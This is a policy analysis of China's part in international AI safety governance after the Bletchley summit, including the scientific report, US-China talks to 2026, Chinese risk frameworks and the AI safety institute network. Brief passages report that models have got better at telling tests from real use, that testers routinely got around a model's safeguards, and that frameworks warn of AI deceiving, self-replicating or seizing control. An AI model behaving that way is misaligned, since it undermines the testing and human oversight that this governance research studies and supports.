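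Later hosts did much to change the subject. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned that a wider agenda could entangle the summits in broader social and regulatory disputes. They wanted a core track on advanced AI, with membership based on criteria such as a country's AI capabilities and whether leading developers fell under its jurisdiction. China would easily have met those criteria, but it would have had much more difficulty showing the "aligned interests" called for in the testing statement.

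Velasco and colleagues also judged the first two summits a success, crediting them with the Bletchley Declaration, the company commitments and the scientific report. They were not neutral, since the 30 authors include Ben Garfinkel and Robert Trager, who had both argued for inviting China, and organisers of the earlier summits attended the workshop that informed the memo. But they also include Yi Zeng and several other researchers at Chinese institutions, so at least some Chinese specialists thought the format was worth keeping.

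### The scientific report

China has stayed involved in the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned from a group of experts under Yoshua Bengio. Each participating government nominated someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, and China nominated Yi Zeng for the interim edition of May 2024. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, served as senior advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

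A government with a seat on the panel can object to drafts, but Bengio and his writers decide what goes in the report, and no government has to accept the findings. The report also makes no policy recommendations. China has therefore joined only a shared effort to describe the evidence. That was the first item on the agenda set at Bletchley, and it is the part governments have most clearly carried out.

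More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. They reported that in 2025 several companies had added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Sebastián Lehuedé had called such dangers hypothetical in 2023. The experts also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes test results less reliable.

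The United States, Britain's closest ally, declined to back the 2026 edition, according to *TIME*, while China, Britain and the EU supported it. Opponents of the invitation had worried instead that Beijing would remain in the process and strip it of substance.

### Washington and Beijing

President Biden and President Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, thirteen days after the Bletchley summit closed. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. Officials held those talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul AI summit. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

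The two presidents did agree, in Lima in November 2024, that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was narrower than anything agreed at Bletchley but much clearer, because it identified a specific decision that neither government would leave to AI.

AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes it as one of the technology issues that the leaders "lightly" discussed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors (quoted in Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments had agreed to hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental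 dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The talks took another four months to arrange. In July, sources told Reuters that the two sides would meet in September for their first dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Negotiators then discussed AI alongside trade just before Xi's state visit to Washington (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

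During Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments published these points. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that China had agreed to the term (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese release, summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses the term "AI".

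An incident channel could be very useful if, for example, an AI-run cyberattack seemed to come from the other country. But Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Two days before the announcement, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had said that a practical arrangement should identify the responsible departments, set out which incidents require notification, and bring officials and technical experts together regularly (China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026)). The published outcomes included a dialogue but settled neither of his first two points. The Associated Press described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on detail (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

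On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious plan, in which the two countries would use the next round of talks, in Shenzhen, to share methods for testing models as well as create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Britain had kept China out of the session on testing at Bletchley, but three years later the American government was planning to discuss testing with China directly. Sharing a method can mean anything from explaining a general procedure to handing over the test questions used to check whether a model can design a pathogen, and Bessent's plan did not specify which.

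Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go well beyond the nuclear pledge from Lima, and it covers a subject Bletchley had mostly avoided. The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but the report does not mention a military pledge. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

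The September agreements are better evidence of agreement than the November pledge because both governments published them, but they only set up talks and a way to make contact. Neither country has publicly accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

The two leaders also disagreed about wider rules. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). At Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Beijing risks little by making a proposal that Washington is sure to refuse, so the proposal is weaker evidence of China's intentions than it seems. Even so, China was not the only obstacle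 to a global agreement in 2026, and perhaps not the main one.

These meetings also bear on Bill Drexel's worry that China would not keep AI safety separate from its rivalry with America. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xi still called for cooperation on AI risks, which gives some support to Trager's view that rivals could work on a shared danger while competing elsewhere. But the dialogue started only after the two countries had moved from a trade war to a truce, which fits Drexel's view.

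### Frontier risk inside China

Chinese policy on frontier risk changed a good deal after 2023, mostly through guidance and voluntary promises. In February 2024, TC260, a national standards committee, published security requirements for companies that offer chatbots and similar services. In the introduction, the committee told these companies to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

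A company could pass the tests in the same document without learning whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The company needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. It also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, with a refusal rate of at least 95%. The main categories of unacceptable content included threats to the political system, discrimination and violations of other people's rights.

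In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system of oversight to ensure the safety of AI. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The final text of the Bletchley Declaration had dropped a milder sentence about systems seeking influence. If China had wanted that sentence removed, it would have been odd for a Chinese committee to publish a stronger one ten months later. The framework's second version, published in September 2025, added a principle on preventing loss of control, though neither version is binding.

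In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, set up safety teams and be more open about their work. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted that these commitments overlapped considerably with what companies had promised in Seoul. The main difference was that the Chinese companies did not commit to stop developing a model whose risks they could not control.

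The most serious testing came from researchers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "red lines" for intolerable dangers and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, manipulation, deception and self-replication. It found that none crossed a red line, though many crossed a yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The Bletchley summit was about these kinds of dangers, and the laboratory's method resembles that of the leading American companies.

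It is much less clear whether Chinese developers were doing the same. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Max Tegmark leads, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F in its *AI Safety Index* that same month. Anthropic, the highest-scoring American company, got only a C+. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and Chinese companies may do testing they do not disclose.

### How much the invitation caused

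China would not have signed a declaration on catastrophic risk in November 2023 if the British government had not invited it to the summit that issued the declaration. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The invitation very probably also led to China's early place on the panel for the scientific report, because the governments represented at Bletchley set the report up. Without the invitation, China might have joined the panel later, and it did help to create the UN's own scientific panel in 2025, but it would have missed the interim edition of the report and probably the first full one.

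The link to company commitments is weaker. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments at a summit that grew out of Bletchley, and the 17 Chinese companies that made similar promises seven months later may well have modelled them on Seoul's. But South Korea and Britain could have approached Zhipu even if no Chinese vice-minister had gone to Bletchley, though the invitation may have made this easier. The two Chinese companies that attended Bletchley did not sign in Seoul.

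The United States and China agreed to talks on AI at Woodside soon after Bletchley. Bletchley may have made this easier, since both governments had just signed a text about catastrophic harm, but at most it probably supplied some shared language and made the talks slightly less controversial. Diplomats prepare a meeting between presidents over months, and both governments had their own reasons to put AI on the agenda. Ritchie and colleagues stress that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry and China's economic weight. Neither country is likely to have needed Britain to bring them together.

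Other factors explain the changes inside China better than the summit does. Chinese scientists were already worried. In October 2023, Yao and others met Western researchers at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire, and they published a joint call for action on AI risks on the eve of the Bletchley summit. Several Chinese academics also signed the paper that month calling for tighter regulation. These scientists had better access to Chinese officials than any British minister did, and some advised the government. The summit may have given them an occasion to speak and some official cover, which would be a real but indirect effect of inviting China.

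China's earlier rules explain some of its later positions. Its 2021 ethical norms already included the principle that AI should always remain under human control. Wu Zhaohui repeated this at Bletchley and Xi repeated it in Shenzhen, so these statements are not evidence of British influence. The July 2023 chatbot rules likewise explain why mandatory testing concentrates on content. Neither set of rules explains the newer warnings about self-replication and biological weapons, which fit the scientists' concerns much better.

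Chinese officials also presented the 2024 framework as a way of carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced two weeks before Bletchley, rather than the Bletchley declaration. Governments like to credit their own leaders, so this does not prove that Bletchley had no influence. But supporters of the invitation had argued that China would adopt rules it had helped to write. If they were right, we would expect the declaration to feature more in Chinese policy than it does.

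Rising AI capabilities best explain the talks of 2026. In Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the technology specialist Kyle Chan said it was "really the time" for them. He cited growing concern in China about AI risks and the arrival of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had raised cybersecurity fears. He said the use of AI by terrorists or criminals for cyberattacks or new bioweapons had moved from "the theoretical realm" to real risk. After one round of talks in Geneva, there was a gap of more than two years, until more dangerous models appeared. We would expect steady progress from 2023 onwards if Bletchley had been the main cause.

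Relations between Trump and Xi improved at about the same time, so it is difficult to separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of the new models. The models gave the two governments something to discuss, and better relations led to meetings where they could discuss it. Neither depended on Britain inviting China to Bletchley, so the September agreements would probably look much the same if China had never attended.

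The evidence for Garfinkel and Heim's claim that 2023 offered a brief opening is stronger than this might suggest. Over the next year or two, no other forum produced a text on frontier risk that both the United States and China backed, apart from the narrow nuclear pledge in Lima. The two countries supported each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024, but those dealt mainly with development and trustworthy use. The later summits either avoided catastrophic risk or produced statements that one of the two countries did not sign.

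The evidence supports their explanation for the opening less well. They thought Chinese policy would soon become difficult to influence, but Beijing was still revising its guidance on loss of control in late 2025. Its willingness to sign a Western-led text about catastrophic risk seems to have faded much earlier, by the Seoul summit. That fits Clifford's view that China signed because it felt behind, and it suggests that waiting until the second summit to invite China would have been too late to get it to sign.

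## Why China is outside the network of AI safety institutes

At Bletchley, Yi Zeng called for a network of AI safety institutes. A year later, ten members founded such a network without China. Elmgren and Guest reported that week, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, that the organisers had not invited China.

China's absence from the network has four common explanations: China may have had no national institute to send, the founders may have seen the work as a matter of national security, they may have drawn the members from an earlier agreement among like-minded countries, or Beijing may have preferred the UN and never asked to join. If China only lacked an institute, it should have been able to join once it had one. But if the founders wanted to keep China out, the willingness to include it at Bletchley never extended to the technical work that followed.

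### What the institutes do

AI safety institutes let governments check companies' safety claims for themselves. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) compares the institutes to the American road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. The institutes test models, study their risks, and write guidance for companies and other testers.

In November 2024, the American and British institutes shared early findings from a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and whether its safeguards worked. TIME reported that both found testers could routinely get around the safeguards. Companies mostly give this kind of access voluntarily, so an institute that shares their secrets too widely may lose it.

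The institutes vary a lot. Britain's started with a budget of £50 million a year and has over 100 full-time staff (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). The EU's AI Office is a regulator that does almost no research, but it represents the EU when the institutes meet.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network began with the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, released on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. Its signatories were the ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. They stated their ambition to develop a network "among key partners". In September, Gina Raimondo and the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, announced the initial members. Kenya had joined the group, while Germany and Italy would take part only through the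 EU.

The members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned four kinds of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced models
- testing, including joint exercises and common best practices
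- guidance on matters such as how to interpret test results
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development, by sharing information and tools with them

The members qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so nobody had to share anything.

They also chose three subjects that urgently needed cooperation: synthetic content (such as faked images and voices used for fraud), the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment for advanced models. Governments and foundations provided $11 million for research on synthetic content. Members used software from Britain and Singapore in a pilot of joint testing (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

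The US institute was the Network's first chair, but its director resigned shortly after President Trump took office in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

The Network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members confirmed the new name at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

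In mid-2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice for outside testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members that founded the network, so China was still not a member.

### Whether China had a body to send

China had no official national AI safety institute when the Network started. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, concludes that the lack of one "at least in part precluded" China from formally joining.

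But several founding members had no institute either. Elmgren and Guest point out that neither Kenya nor Australia had set one up by November 2024. In France, two research bodies ran a testing programme that the government had not yet named as an institute. The founders described themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which was broad enough to cover all three countries.

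China had a better technical claim to membership than some of the countries that joined. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, identified several government-linked Chinese bodies doing similar work to the British and American institutes. They included the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an industry ministry think tank that tests AI models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had developed a test covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Either could have represented China if both China and the network's members had wanted it to.

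Agreeing on which body should become China's national AI safety institute would have been difficult. Beijing and Shanghai had each recently set up a local safety body, and Elmgren and Guest describe the two as already competing for promotion to the national level. They also suggest that Chinese leaders may have hesitated to create an institute on a Western model because it would be embarrassing if the other institutes then didn't invite it to join them.

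China's lack of an institute made it easier for the founders not to invite it, and may have delayed China's decisions. Having an institute can't have been a firm condition of entry, because Kenya and Australia joined without one.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Soon afterwards China created a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which provides a partial test of this explanation. CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025, alongside the Paris summit. On its website it claimed the role of "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions around the world. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended several side events, describes it as apparently China's response to the American and British institutes.

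CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing bodies:

- Tsinghua University, which is also its main contact point
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is also part of the industry ministry

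With a coalition, the government did not have to choose between rival institutions. The coalition left out the local safety bodies in Beijing and Shanghai. Several of its leading figures were already well known abroad, including Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, promoted it in Paris and in the South China Morning Post.

Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also observes. Its exact relationship with the government was unclear, although Fu wrote that it had government support.

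CnAISDA weakens the claim that China is outside the Network because it has no institute. Its coalition structure is acceptable, since Network members Canada and France organised their institutes in a similar way. But CnAISDA had still not joined by mid-2026, more than a year after its launch.

This doesn't prove that the members were keeping China out. They could reasonably doubt whether a group with an unclear link to its government counts as a "government mandated office". The Network also had the same ten members in 2026 as in 2024, and India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, was not among them either. The members may not have been admitting anyone new.

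CnAISDA is also some evidence that the Bletchley invitation had an effect inside China. Singer and colleagues trace its international origins to the summit, where Chinese experts and officials encountered the new British and American institutes. They argue that this, along with other international contacts, made AI safety a more respectable subject for Chinese policy. But Chinese scientists had been discussing catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, and they could have read about the institutes without going to Bletchley. The summit probably gave them a stronger argument for something some of them would have wanted anyway.

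### The Seoul signatories

Nine of the Network's ten founding members had signed the Seoul Statement of Intent. Those nine came from the group that had discussed testing, without China, at Sunak's meeting on the second day of the Bletchley summit, so in a sense the Network grew out of that meeting. This is the simplest explanation for most of the membership.

China's missing signature does not fully explain its absence from the network. Kenya joined without having signed, while Germany and Italy signed but did not become members in their own right. Elmgren and Guest therefore argue that the missing signature would not necessarily have kept China out.

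China may not have had the chance to sign the statement, because governments released it on the summit's first day, before the Chinese delegation joined. China's decision not to sign the ministers' text was separate and doesn't show that Beijing rejected the Network.

The founders started with the Seoul list but were willing to change it. They added Kenya and could also have added China, so the list doesn't explain why they decided to leave China out.

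### National security

The remarks TIME quoted from Raimondo's speech in San Francisco don't mention China or national security, so they don't show a security motive for China's absence from the network. She told delegates that they "can't release models that are going to endanger people" and that AI should serve people, "not the other way around". She also argued that safety helps innovation by creating trust.

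Just before the network met, the US institute announced a taskforce on AI and national security, which it would chair. The taskforce would include the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and would cover nuclear, biological and cyber risks as well as conventional military capabilities. An institute doing this kind of work would have good reason to be cautious about having Chinese officials at its meetings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said in a recorded message to the delegates that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road".

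Some of CnAISDA's members would probably make the United States more cautious. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List. The China Center for Information Industry Development has a military branch that offers testing services and helps develop products for both military and civilian use. An American official would struggle to explain sharing AI tests with a group that includes these two organizations.

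National security doesn't fully explain China's exclusion. The Network's work on faked images and voices would have revealed little of military value. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the San Francisco meeting, according to DigiChina. Two months earlier, Raimondo had said that officials were still deciding who might come "in terms of scientists". A scientist can take home technical details as easily as an official can, so the organisers must either have been confident that those sessions were harmless or have worried mainly about giving the Chinese government a formal seat.

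Security concerns would also affect some of the Network's work more than the rest. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) advises the British and American institutes not to share unreleased models or their test results with the whole Network, even though its members are mostly allies. If they follow that advice, China would not see the most sensitive material even as a member.

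### China's preference for the United Nations

In July 2026 a Chinese diplomat in Geneva again supported AI governance "within the UN framework", according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). If Beijing saw the Network as a Western club competing with the UN, it might not have wanted to join.

But China's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation very well. China attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which weren't UN meetings. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO, which China founded, as a push to shape AI governance outside the UN system. In July 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for a Chinese institute that could take part in the growing network. They weren't speaking for the government, but CnAISDA launched seven months later with government support.

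CnAISDA's founders tried to combine the two approaches. In a document they shared at the launch, they called for the UN to be the "central platform" for consultations, while AI safety institutes would promote dialogue on common risks and share best practices. China could therefore join the Network without giving up its position on the UN.

Neither DigiChina nor Elmgren and Guest report that China asked to join or that the founders refused a request. DigiChina calls the reasons for China's absence "unclear". Beijing might have asked privately and dropped the idea after a discouraging answer, which would leave no public record.

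The founders most likely began with the allies who had already worked together on testing, and left China out because the United States in particular did not want to give it a formal place. China had no institute, so they never had to defend that choice. Beijing's preference for the UN probably mattered least, though it may have made the Chinese government less inclined to complain.

### Partial membership

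Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three levels of membership. Core members would vote and have access to everything the Network shared. Associate members would join working groups and see some of the material, but not vote. Observers, which could include universities, companies or individual experts, would contribute to particular projects.

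They suggested that China could be an associate, or that Chinese institutions could be observers if members did not want to include the government. They compared this to Bletchley, where China attended some meetings but not others. They also recommended trying out new partners on short projects with a fixed end date, so that a failed collaboration would do limited damage.

Observer status is easier for the allies to accept, since they could invite a university without recognising a Chinese government body. It is less useful if they want China to act on the results, because a university can't commit the Chinese government to anything. Associate status would solve that problem, but it would give China a lower rank than Kenya in a field where China is far more advanced. In 2023 China Daily called a similar arrangement at Bletchley "ludicrous", though China still attended.

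Velasco and colleagues also warned that if the summits relied heavily on the Network, China might feel excluded and participate less. They recommended exploring ways for the Network to work with countries outside it. UK AISI's account of the 2026 meeting mentions guests from industry and civil society, but no associate members or observers.

### Topics that reveal little

Another option is to choose subjects on which rivals can cooperate without revealing much. For example, in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

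Bucknall and colleagues considered the risk that cooperation on AI safety would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or allow sabotage. They judged that the safer subjects included shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about a model or the computing power used to train it. They thought cooperation on testing was harder, but still worth considering for less sensitive capabilities.

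This complicates the case for including China in the Network, whose main work is testing. But some parts of a test are much more sensitive than others.

Suppose the British institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory want a common way to measure whether a model helps novices plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. They recruit 200 people with no training in biology. Half can use the internet, and the other half can use the internet and the model. If 10 of the first 100 produce a workable plan and 25 of the second 100 do, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

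The two sides could share any of the following:

| What they share | What each side would learn | How it could misuse this |
|---|---|---|
| The design of the experiment and how to report results | What the other side measures and how it decides that a model is dangerous | It could push for a standard that favours its own companies |
| Software for running tests | How the other side organises and records its tests | Very little, unless someone hides a flaw in jointly built software |
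| Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model | How capable a model is when an expert user pushes it | It could improve its own models or get more dangerous help from existing ones |
| The detailed tasks and marking guide | Which steps experts think are hardest for a weapon-maker | It could use them as a guide to building a weapon, or train a model to pass the test |
| Results for an unreleased model | The strengths and weaknesses of a rival's next product | It could copy promising research or exploit the weaknesses |

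The techniques for getting the best performance from a model cause the most difficulty. Testers need them because a model may fail at a task it can do when prompted skilfully, but the same techniques can make the model more useful for other things. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products.

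Thurnherr recommends that the British and American institutes share testing standards and software with the Network by default, but decide case by case whether to share detailed methods. This advice was for a Network without China. The institutes would presumably be more careful with a Chinese partner, and the detailed methods might be too sensitive to share with it.

As a compromise, British and Chinese testers could use the same design but write their own tasks and keep them secret. They would exchange only the overall result, such as the 15 percentage points in the example, so neither side would learn anything about making a pathogen. But they could not check whether the other side's tasks were equally difficult or whether its testers had tried hard enough to get dangerous answers out of the model, so a lazy or dishonest tester could report that a dangerous model was safe.

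The two sides could partly solve this by first practising together on a harmless task, such as planning an ordinary chemistry experiment. If both got similar results from the same public model, each would have some reason to trust the other's methods. Similar results would not show that the other side was being honest about the secret tests.

China can already read much of what is safe to share. The Network's 2026 guide covers how to choose tests, compare results and improve a model's performance during testing. Canada's institute has argued separately that testers should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold sensitive details about weapons and cyberattacks. China therefore loses little general knowledge by being outside the Network, but it misses the joint exercises and the chance to influence the methods. Its absence also means that members learn less about how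 Chinese testers work.

The American plan of November 2026 to share testing methods directly with China would probably run into the same difficulty with anything listed below the first two rows of the table.

### Contacts outside the Network

Being in the Network evidently doesn't stop a country from working with China. In October 2024, the new Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance hosted a meeting on AI safety with the British institute. Britain was then helping to found the Network, which met in San Francisco a month later. Singapore, another founding member, has gone further and worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

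Scientists have the longest-running contacts. Yao is a main organiser of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have jointly warned about malicious use of AI and loss of human control over it. At a later meeting in Venice, they identified verification as a possible area for cooperation. Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and the policy scholar Gao Qiqi also joined Western researchers in writing a 2024 *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks.

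These experts can speak more freely than officials, but they can't share government tests or commit their governments to anything. Their influence depends on who listens to them at home. Xue, for example, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee behind its 2021 ethical norms for AI.

China also works with most of the Network's members on the scientific report that began at Bletchley, and that work doesn't require anyone to exchange secret tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists China and every Network member except the United States among those that nominated experts to its advisory panel.

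Other projects bring in Chinese companies and state bodies. Yi Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh again worked together to lead the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with Qiao Qian of Renmin University. Its contributors included CAICT, Huawei and China's large telecoms companies.

In October 2026 the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, which had attended the Bletchley summit, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief staff on Chinese AI safety. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and Google DeepMind has joined discussions hosted by Concordia, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the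 United States agreed to do the same.

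## What inclusion cost in depth and trust

Critics of the invitation expected China's presence to weaken the summit's text and make allies share less with Britain. They rarely mentioned that admitting China to only part of the summit might also have made Beijing less willing to cooperate later. The effect on the text is the easiest to check, because the Bletchley Declaration can be compared with the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 published, without China, two days earlier.

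### The G7 code and the declaration

The G7 code is much more specific than the declaration. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 11 actions that the G7 governments ask developers to take, from testing models to protecting personal data.

| | Bletchley Declaration | G7 code of conduct |
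|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Governments | Organisations that develop advanced AI |
| Dangers it names | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models, among others |
| Testing | A "particularly strong responsibility" of developers | Internal and independent outside tests, in secure conditions, at several points in a model's life |
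| Publication | "Context-appropriate" openness about plans | A report on every significant new release, with test results and known limitations |
| Security of the models | Nothing | Limits on access to model weights, and a programme to detect insider threats |
| Follow-up | Another meeting in 2024 and support for shared research | Regular review, and proposals for monitoring tools |

(Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.)

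Outsiders could check whether a company had followed some parts of the code. For example, they would notice if a developer released a major model without a report on its tests. But "context-appropriate" openness is so vague that almost any company could claim to provide it.

However, the G7 governments gave most of these fairly demanding tasks to companies and took on few themselves. They committed to work with the OECD and others on proposals for monitoring, and to review the code. They also accepted that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches", which is close to the declaration's language about national circumstances. The code is voluntary, and companies need only follow it in proportion to the risks.

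The G7 countries followed up on 1 December 2023, when their digital ministers endorsed a wider framework that included the code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first such policy package that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on. In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary scheme in which developers report how they follow the code. Because developers write these reports themselves, measuring compliance would require comparing them with the companies' internal test records.

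The Bletchley signatories also kept most of their few promises, since the next summit took place and the scientific report was published. The G7's follow-up went further mainly because its text contained more commitments.

### Whether China made the declaration weaker

The declaration and the code have different purposes, which probably explains much of the gap. A code of conduct needs specific instructions to be useful, whereas leaders can issue a joint declaration just to show that they agree. The G7 leaders also issued a short political statement on 30 October, which the U.S. government published. In it they "recognize the need to manage risks", "affirm" the importance of inclusive governance and "welcome" the code. China had no part in writing this statement, yet it uses the same verbs that recur throughout the Bletchley Declaration.

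The G7 also had a head start. Its members had been working from the OECD principles since May, while Britain, a few weeks before the summit, was still persuading China to attend.

The number of signatories is a less convincing explanation. The more demanding ministerial statement at Seoul six months later had nearly as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration, but China was not among them. This is the best evidence that China's signature made the Bletchley declaration somewhat shallower. It isn't conclusive, because governments had six more months to think about the subject, and Brazil and Ireland didn't sign at Seoul either.

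China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul, and the other participants still agreed on a stronger text. So if China's inclusion weakened the Bletchley declaration, it was probably because Britain wanted China to sign, not because Chinese officials were present. Britain could have invited China, written a more demanding declaration and accepted that Beijing might refuse it. But if Beijing had refused, Sunak would have lost his main answer to critics who had said that no agreement with China was possible.

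Leaving China out evidently did not guarantee a detailed text. The testing statement, which China did not back, is more specific than the declaration about what governments should do, but less specific than the G7 code about the dangers. The UK government's text mentions national security, public safety and "significant societal harms", but not biological weapons or self-replication. All seven G7 members backed the statement three days after publishing their code, which named both.

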